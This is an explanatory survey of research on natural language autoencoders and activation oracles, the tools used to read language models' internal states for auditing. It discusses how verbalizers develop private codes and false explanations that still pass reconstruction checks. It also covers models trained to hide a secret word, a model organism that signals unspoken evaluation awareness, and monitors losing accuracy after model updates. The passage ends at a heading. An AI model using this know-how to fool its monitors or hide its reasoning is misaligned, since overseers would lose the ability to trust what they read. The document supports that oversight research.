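Every verbalizer begins by imitating Claude's guesses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment that tested how much a verbalizer's later output depends on those guesses by replacing them with false ones. The experimenters trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

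The first experiment added a harmless sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, after the Roman senator Cato, to the end of each of Claude's guesses. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably included this sentence in its explanations. It disappeared within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning steps, probably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information.

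They then made the addition harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote. One guess compared the items of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 percent after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, including one about a graduate of Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city. Reinforcement learning is therefore good at removing material that doesn't vary usefully with the activation.

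But false statements can vary with the activation. In the main experiment, Claude identified the important features of each snippet and then wrote something related to them but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, the experimenters ran both NLAs on 1,000 new snippets. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and judged whether each was true of the snippet. The experimenters call the true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model computed.

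| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance of the NLA at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same explained variance, but one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. The training objective hardly distinguishes them, as with the tied codes of the VAE. Here the warm start largely decided the outcome, so much of the truth in an NLA's explanations may come from Claude's guesses about the text.

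Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the ordinary NLA much less truthful. The ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent while its reconstruction improved. Neither NLA had collapsed. Like the answers of the always-wrong monitor, the false text is informative to a reader that can reinterpret it, but only the reconstructor has learned to do so.

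#### How can false text give a good reconstruction?

The experimenters offer two hypotheses. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on the few true parts of an explanation. Even when Claude was making things up, it almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the word at its position. *Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with a test on an NLA for Gemma 3 12B. That NLA's explanations nearly always have three parts, the last of which describes the final token, as the warm-start instructions require. Removing the first two parts harmed the reconstruction only a little, but removing the last part harmed it a great deal. The experimenters also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached an explained variance of 0.67.

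If this is right, much of an ordinary explanation is padding that hardly affects the score. Consistent with this, *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small length penalty cut the explanations of a Qwen3-8B NLA by 28 percent with almost no change in explained variance, while a larger penalty cut them by about 40 percent and lowered it by 0.015. The parts about the general situation, which an auditor most wants to read, would then be the ones that training does least to keep accurate.

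The second hypothesis is that the false claims carry information. Claude's inventions were related to the snippets, so they may have varied with them in ways the reconstructor could learn. The experimenters compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's favourite animal by training on numbers that model generated. This would be a private code that survives paraphrase and translation. Both hypotheses could be partly true. One could begin to separate them by replacing the false claims in each explanation with those from an unrelated text's explanation, while keeping the part about the final token. If the reconstruction got much worse, the false claims must have been informative.

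A quick follow-up by the same experimenters shows that different kinds of text can get similar scores. They gave an NLA a warm start with the last 64 tokens of the snippet as the target instead of a description. Before reinforcement learning, its explained variance was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a standard NLA trained alongside it. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.67, about the same as the standard NLA's. It wrote loose imitations of the input, usually with the right last word and often with the right subject, but with invented details.

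These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000 documents for the same model. Larger NLAs appear to be considerably more truthful. In Anthropic's tests of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those about named people or things and 24 percent of those about details. That NLA's explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA. Nobody has repeated the false warm start on a model of that size, so it isn't known whether a more capable verbalizer would correct Claude's false guesses or learn to use them better.

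## Explanations that identify an internal state without describing it truly

In the experiment with false guesses, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learned to write explanations that were nearly all untrue, yet it rebuilt activations from them almost as well as an ordinary NLA. Šekrst and Geld give a general reason why this can happen. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation passes the reconstruction test if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
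2. For that, the explanation only has to single out the activation from others.
3. An explanation can single out an activation while making false claims about it.
4. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that the explanation is true.

In one example, the first part of an explanation links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second part interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If the second part were deleted, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector.

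One objection is that true claims should usually help more than false ones, so training should favour them. The deletion experiments of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this some noisy support, since true claims usually mattered more. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, which would also explain why false claims on a related subject helped. They add that false claims did not become rarer, as they should have if training favoured true ones.

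Both sides could be partly right. True claims are closer to the text on average, so the score has some connection with truth. For a passage about Korean history, an explanation about French cooking would probably produce a very different vector, while one that names the wrong king might produce almost the same vector as a correct explanation. The connection is useful to an auditor only if the score falls noticeably when a single claim changes from true to false.

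### Telling activations apart and telling claims apart

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï measured this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the candidate's score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation. This scoring favours the NLA, because a human reader can't compare a text with an activation directly.

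The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Another language model then produced altered versions of the original explanation, each with one claim changed. In one case, the only change to an explanation containing nine claims was from "trademark" to "copyright". Against such altered versions, the original won 60.2 percent of the time on average over 35 conversations, where guessing would give 50 percent.

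The result was 10.2 percentage points above chance, or about 1.5 times the standard error of 6.7 points. If the reconstructor could not distinguish the two versions, a result at least this far from 50 percent would still occur about 13 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, which is consistent with either no ability or a moderate one. If the true rate is 60 percent, it would take about 60 conversations to put the result two standard errors above chance. Some further evidence of a weak ability comes from a test in which Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false. The original then won between 48 and 51 percent of comparisons for all six kinds of swap.

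The altered explanations still identified the correct activation among 40 candidates 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals.

The geometry helps explain why one false claim costs so little. The vector rebuilt from an original explanation already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface, the new error is

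√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, which matches the average Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Lightly rewording an explanation while keeping its claims true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A reworded true explanation therefore scores worse on this measure than a false one that keeps nearly all of the original wording.

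Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was true. This is doubtful, because the ordinary NLA in the false-guess experiment, built for the same model, made plausible claims only 7.6 percent of the time. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which alone could keep the result near 50 percent. The experiment is better evidence that the score is insensitive to single claims than that it can't detect truth. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to NLA training that rewards ranking true explanations above altered ones.

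*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) had already found a similar gap with a closely related tool for Qwen3-8B. The vector rebuilt from a description matched the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the two networks work together and doesn't show that the descriptions are good. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a rough topic and a few details can supply. In one example, Alice gave apples to Bob in the original text, but Sarah gave away marbles in the description.

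Sometimes a description lacked the right detail even though the activation contained it. When the model was about to answer multiplication problems such as 4 × 7, a linear probe could always read the first digit of a two-digit answer from the activation, but Chalnev's descriptions never contained the exact answer.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by flipping each to a false alternative and leaving the rest of the explanation alone. Let r be the reconstruction score, scaled so that a mismatched explanation gets 0 on average and a perfect reconstruction gets 1. For each claim, the test computes

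drop = r(explanation) − r(explanation with the claim flipped)

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. This tests only whether the reconstruction depends on the claim, not whether the claim is true.

The explanations of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84. Another language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in them, of which 2.1 percent were grounded. This share was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10. The score seems to depend mainly on the gist of an explanation. Paraphrased explanations kept 89 percent of the score, but explanations with their content words masked kept only 4 percent.

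The result depends on making very small edits. An earlier editing model often also rewrote text around the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

The 2 percent is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the flipping test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28, or 7.5 percent. This correction is rough because names and numbers may behave differently from topics. Flipping claims one at a time can also miss facts that several claims convey together. If an explanation mentions flour, an oven and a cake, changing any one of them may leave the reconstructor with enough to infer a recipe.

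Many of the specific facts may not be in the activation. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered about 6 percent of specific facts at a single position, compared with 18 percent for the gist. A verbalizer that writes detailed explanations from such an activation has to guess many of the details.

### Private codes in a synthetic setting

Dingeto also built a setting in which the truth of every claim was known. Small language models learned from artificial stories with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. An NLA then described an activation taken after the first three slots and before the last two. The table shows one of its explanations, which scored 0.94.

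| Slot | Explanation | Actual story | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending | shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and barely on the true one. The story's activity was chosen at random and came after the activation, so "paint" couldn't have been a report of it. The verbalizer used the word to encode other information. Dingeto found such private codes in all five runs of standard training, three on these stories and two on a similar set about a marketplace.

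To test whether the codes were specific to the verbalizer and its reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at reading explanations. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded sentences, gave almost the same results.

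This doesn't contradict the failure to find private codes in released NLAs. When Denamganaï had another model reword that NLA's explanations, the rewording lowered the score by a median of only 2.1 percent of the gap between the original explanation and another activation's. Dingeto's paraphrase test also left most of the score intact. In the artificial stories, the explanations could vary only in a few slots, so the words chosen for those slots had to carry almost any information. An explanation of ordinary text can get most of its score from a roughly accurate gist. A warm start alone can't explain the difference, because the NLAs in the artificial setting also began by learning from correct descriptions.

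Released NLAs may still contain codes despite the paraphrase results, because rewording doesn't remove a code that lies in the claims themselves. Flipping claims could expose such a code, since its claims would be both grounded and false. Dingeto found few grounded claims of any kind in the released NLA, but this test misses a lot. Pythia-160M, a small model that Dingeto trained further on ordinary text, gives another reason for caution. Of the words its verbalizer stated, 48 percent were grounded and only 6 percent were true.

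### More useful and less truthful

Explanations can also become more useful while their claims become less reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B with the standard method. They used a language model to judge whether the source text supported each claim, how well the explanations were written, and whether a reader could answer questions from them.

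An index of confabulation rose with explained variance, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. But half of the index measures writing defects, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. So the correlations don't establish that better reconstruction causes false claims, though they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it removes them.

To measure usefulness, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. They divided the probability the judge gave the correct answer after reading the right explanation by the probability it gave after reading the other text's explanation. The logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats during training. At 0.6 nats, the right explanation makes the correct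 answer 1.8 times as probable as the other explanation does, and at 1.2 nats, 3.3 times as probable.

Most of the improvement came from the other text's explanation becoming more misleading. The right explanation added 0.19 to 0.29 nats over no explanation at the start, and 0.31 to 0.49 later. Since the judge began at 50 percent, this means the typical probability of the correct answer rose from about 60–67 percent to 68–82 percent. The explanations did become more informative, but by less than the full ratio suggests.

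### Information that a single guess cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also identify useful information that the NLA objective can't reward. The reconstructor has to output one vector. If activations have length 1 and μ is the average of all activations compatible with an explanation, the lowest possible average squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible squared error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose activations and guesses both have length 1, and an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. Without an explanation, the average is zero and the best possible error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero. A guess of "right" then has an error of 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so the expected error is still 2.

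The explanation "right or up" rules out two of the four directions, so it gives the same one bit of information. The average of the two remaining directions is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, and the best possible error falls to 0.59. Training would therefore reward the verbalizer for "right or up" and not for "horizontal", even if an auditor needed to know whether the direction was horizontal.

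Flow-NLA, the alternative Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. In their example, the true direction is "right", or (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate. From the copy alone, the probability of "right" is 51 percent and the probability of "up" is 44 percent, so the best estimate is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the explanation "horizontal", the probability of "right" rises to 96 percent, the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the squared error drops to 0.008.

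The verbalizer's reward sums these errors over many noise levels. It comes from a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation, much like the objective of a variational autoencoder. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is now about ln 2 nats, the one bit it contains. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on how accurately the source text can be classified from an explanation, the share of claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support, and the number of writing defects per explanation.

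| Model | Training | Classification | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

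Flow-NLA made fewer false or unsupported claims with about the same classification accuracy, but it was slightly worse at predicting how two of the three models would respond to users. Most of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted, as were 76 to 93 percent of the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic released.

It isn't clear why Flow-NLA confabulates less. Its objective rewards more kinds of information but still doesn't require the wording to be true. If the verbalizer always wrote "banana" for horizontal activations, the reconstructor could learn the association, and the reward would be the same as for a true description. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

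### Rewarding true claims directly

One could instead add a reward for the property that reconstruction leaves out. Dingeto tried rewarding grounded claims in two ways, by training on the best of several explanations and by reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, but neither improved results on the separate claim-flipping test. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Using an outside judge to choose the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

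Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, had more success with a tool that learns to rebuild the source text from an activation. They then trained it to produce outputs that preserved the source's gist, details, names and numbers. On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, it invented the patient's name in 10 percent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 percent for three tools trained to answer questions about activations.

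It also gave the correct name in only 3 percent of cases. Before the preference training, it had invented names in only 6 percent of cases and had never given a correct one, so the preference training didn't make inventions rare. That training improved the recovery of gist and detail on the main test set, but the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from under 1 to 28 percent. On the patient notes, accuracy about the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, the same as guessing without the activation.

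These results make sense if activations at a single position contain much more gist than detail. A reward can train a verbalizer to leave out a name it can't recover from the activations, but not to supply the right one. Dingeto therefore recommends training the monitored model itself so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations.

### Claims about what a state does

All these rewards concern facts about the input text. An auditor also wants to know what an internal state does, and a claim about that can be false even if every claim about the text is true. Šekrst and Geld think researchers need to test such claims by changing the state and observing the model. In their main example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

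NLAs can make such tests easier to set up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to write the second line of a couplet. The explanation suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to mice instead of rabbits and shifted the model's activation accordingly, as they did in the experiment with "reward" and "penalty". About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word that fit the edit, usually "mouse" or "house".

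Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors routinely edit claims about what a state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it stays the same, the score does not support the original claim, and auditors should mark that claim as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can shift the model's activations in the same way and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

Even a successful test may leave more than one interpretation open. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state in Claude distinguishes safety tests from real use, but they doubt that the experiments on evaluation awareness show that this state is a belief about being tested. The experiments would have had the same results if the state only represented that a prompt looked artificial. Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by using prompts for which they predict different results,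 such as a real user's request formatted like a benchmark question.

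## Explanations that only repeat the input text

A true explanation can still be useless to an auditor if it contains only what the monitored model was reading. When a language model processes a hostile film review and a tool reports that the model represents hostility, the report is correct, but anyone who read the review could have written it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by outside means such as prompting.

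For an auditor who has the transcript, the amount of privileged information in a report is

I(X; Z | T) = H(X | T) − H(X | T, Z)

where X is what the auditor wants to know, Z is the report and T is the transcript. If X is whether the review is hostile, the transcript already settles it, so both terms are zero and an accurate report adds nothing. Suppose instead that X is which of three equally likely words a model has learned to hide, and that the transcript gives no hint. A report that always names the right word then supplies log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

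A model computes its activations from its input and its weights, so privileged information has to come from the weights. It may be a fact the model learned in training, or the result of a computation that a reader of the text can't easily reproduce. What counts as privileged depends somewhat on the reader, since a careful reader infers more from the same text.

### Activation oracles

Much of the evidence concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation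 h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Unlike an NLA, an oracle learns from examples with known answers. It trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), such as what tone the prompt required. In others, it answered yes-or-no versions of ordinary classification tasks. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the positions the activations came from.

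*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) puts the number of token-prediction training examples at about 600,000. These examples directly reward the oracle for working out what the nearby text says. The oracle can then answer many questions by recovering that text and reasoning from it, which researchers call text inversion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained oracles to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation, and then trained them to answer questions. On one test, the oracles trained on two or three million sequences in the first stage ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens.

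### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues checked whether earlier tests of such tools required privileged information. They used six datasets from previous work, in which the monitored model reads about something and the tool has to supply a related fact. If the input mentions the United States, for example, the question might be what its currency is. They tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), an early method for training oracles, on Llama 3.1 8B. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the input text and the question but no activations.

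They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text.

| Question | LIT, from activations | Original text only | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
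| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation a star belongs to | 41% | 43% | 42% |

All three methods averaged 64 percent. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 68 percent and LIT averaged 61 percent. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model, reached only 38 percent on Llama and 27 percent on Ministral.

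LIT beat the baseline on both questions about athletes, which could reflect a little privileged information. But an answer counted as correct only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and Li and colleagues point out that this penalises ordinary models, which tend to be wordy. The results with rebuilt text show that text inversion would be enough to get LIT's average score, but not that LIT actually works this way.

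### Answering from the oracle's own knowledge

The star and currency questions also depend on general knowledge, which the oracle shares. To separate the oracle's knowledge from the monitored model's, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and fine-tuned only the monitored model on their biographies. The oracle then had to answer questions about a person from the monitored model's activations.

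When the invented facts fitted stereotypes about people's names, LIT gave the right country of origin 72 percent of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 percent, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the monitored model had learned. In a version with made-up names, foods, sports and countries, LIT scored zero on every question.

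They then taught the made-up facts to the oracle instead of the monitored model. LIT now gave "correct" answers 12 to 45 percent of the time, although the monitored model knew none of the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lower end of that range but hardly the upper end. Similarly, when Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that the Chinese model Qwen3 censors, the oracle did about as well or better without any activations.

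The zero scores are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled dataset and found that fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people with over 80 percent accuracy, but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Knowledge that depends this much on the question's format may be hard for any tool to read. Their more broadly trained oracles still got about 14 percent of answers right on open models and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy got 5 percent on the open models.

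A sound test therefore needs a fact that the text doesn't contain. It also needs a text-only baseline, in which a capable model answers the same questions from the transcript, because test designers can easily underestimate how much can be inferred from the text. Finally, it needs a control model that processes the same text but lacks the fact. If an oracle says "snow" equally often for a model that hides the word "snow" and for one that hides "moon", it isn't reading the word from the activations. When a tool fails such a test, it helps to check whether a simple probe can find the fact, because the activations may not contain it.

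### Models with a planted secret

Models trained to keep a secret come closest to meeting these requirements. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which hints at a secret word without stating it. Their oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best previous interpretability method, even though it had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. They also tested two other kinds of secret, and on two of the three kinds the oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the model's outputs.

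The strongest evidence against text inversion comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models, and each version learned never to say one hidden word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The NLAs' explanations still named the hidden word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

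As a control, all three versions of a model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words. Explanations named the version's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Text inversion can't produce different answers from the same text. The verbalizers came from NLAs for the original models, so they can't have known the words from their own weights either. In Anthropic's audit game, by contrast, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model with the secret.

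Torrielli and colleagues also ran the NLAs on prompts in which an attacker had inserted instructions. Explanations described the attack 13 to 66 times as often at positions inside the inserted text as at positions outside it. These descriptions are accurate and may save an auditor some reading, but the attack is already visible in the transcript.

Oracles can be fairly reliable about a planted word if one accepts fewer answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report 46.6 percent accuracy on the secret-word task. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, 94.3 percent of the kept answers were right, but they had an answer in only 19.4 percent of cases.

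Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles got worse at finding a secret when they trained on the activations of the model that kept it. They made versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, then trained oracles on those versions' activations. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the word for versions that would give clues and had trained only on the word game.

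| The oracle trained on activations from | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to output it, so the information had reached them. They plausibly failed because the word was present throughout training but was never the right answer to a question, so they learned to leave it out. The differences were smaller for versions that refused to give clues, since all the oracles did worse on those. An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the monitored model doesn't represent it.

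### The same words in a different context

A planted word is unusually easy to detect, because fine-tuning can leave traces of it in the activations even when the prompt is about something else. Jakkli and colleagues therefore tried released oracles on the ordinary reasoning of Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that lacked necessary information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. While the model worked on an incomplete problem, they inserted neutral phrases from its work on the complete one, such as "That means we only need to".

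The oracle received activations for the same words from a model in two different situations. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing. The result would be more conclusive if a probe had shown that the activations at these bland phrases encoded the difference between the situations.

In another test, they edited earlier steps of the model's reasoning so that it would change course for a new reason, but left the words under examination unchanged. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before those words. It did better on a multiple-choice version without edits, answering 66 percent correctly compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw the same few words, a difference of three questions out of 15.

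Bauer and colleagues think that some of these failures come from how people use and score oracles. The original oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy looks like chance even if the probability they give to "Yes" is informative. AUC is a better measure in such cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a test of sycophancy (giving the answer a user seems to want), an oracle had 50 percent accuracy but an AUC of 0.83.

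However, Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs for sycophancy, the best of which was 0.60. The objection applies to that result only if they calculated it from the oracle's stated answers rather than its probabilities. The two tests also used different material, so both results may be correct.

Bauer and colleagues tried to train their oracles not to use text inversion. They had a language model split each piece of the monitored model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations might help. No one can guarantee that a question has this property, but the new questions improved results more than any other change. On AObench, a set of tests designed partly to resist text inversion, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With further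 changes, such as reading several layers at once, the score reached 0.435.

On a task about why a model is about to change course, even the original oracle scored higher than Qwen3-8B reading the full text, provided the oracle received the last 50 activations instead of only one. This is some evidence of privileged information, although a stronger reader might have learned more from the text. Bauer and colleagues still report frequent hallucinations and acknowledge that in many settings one can learn the same thing from the model's written reasoning.

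### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether oracles, NLAs and SAEs help explain odd behaviour that arises naturally. Its system, CHIVE, looks for such behaviour in model responses to mostly real user prompts, and an AI agent then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

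Claude Opus 4.8 then read the transcripts and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. It judged 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, first with the transcript alone and then with each of the three tools. None of the tools helped, as they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings the team tried, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero.

The tools influenced the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant fact or misled Claude. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's explanations explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent.

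This test is hard for the tools because every cause is visible in the prompt, and a strong reader can often guess which part matters. With a planted secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is absent from the text, but this doesn't help when the cause is an ordinary parameter name. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how well any tool could do on their test, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

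They also question how much auditors needed NLAs for their published discoveries, such as the faulty training examples that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. They described the behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have helped the models guess it. The auditor would also have to choose between the guesses, and the NLA may have had an advantage there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an explanation that mentions Russian without prompting is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a direct question about Russian, because the question could have prompted the oracle to guess.

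Auditors most want privileged information about what a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Normally they can't check a tool's report of such a suspicion. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label to check such reports against by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. Further training largely removed talk of evaluation from the model's written reasoning.

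The sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and in 14.8 percent of answers to prompts from real chatbot users. When the system prompt told the model it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset tested. But the sign appeared mainly with prompts that looked like test questions, and much less with prompts that might make a model suspect someone's intentions.

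The team then used tools built on the original model to try to predict the sign from activations before the model wrote it. The best of 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 across four datasets. With the oracle's special training switched off, the same question gave 0.362, which is worse than chance. Reversing those answers would give 0.638, so the training may have done little more than correct their direction. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the best version of a method that translates activations into word probabilities reached 0.717.

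Donnelly and colleagues studied only one model, and they note that its obvious cues should have made the task fairly easy. One of their datasets also shows why a high score would have needed a text-only baseline. Its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool that recovered only that word would have looked like an excellent detector of evaluation awareness.

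## When the monitored model changes under the tool

In most of the experiments so far, researchers kept the monitored model fixed while they built and tested a tool for it. In practice, developers keep training their models, and a tool that worked before an update may fail after it. The activations may no longer contain the information the tool was built to read, so no tool can find it there. Or they may still contain it in a form the old tool can't read, which researchers call drift.

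Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for a harmful request and (−1, 0) for a harmless one, and a probe outputs the first number. If further training changes these pairs to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe outputs 0 for both requests, but a new probe that outputs the second number separates them perfectly. If training instead changes both pairs to (0, 0), no probe can separate them. The old probe outputs 0 in either case, so it can't show which change happened. Fitting a new probe to the updated model can, but this requires labelled examples.

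### A model trained to match its own reconstruction

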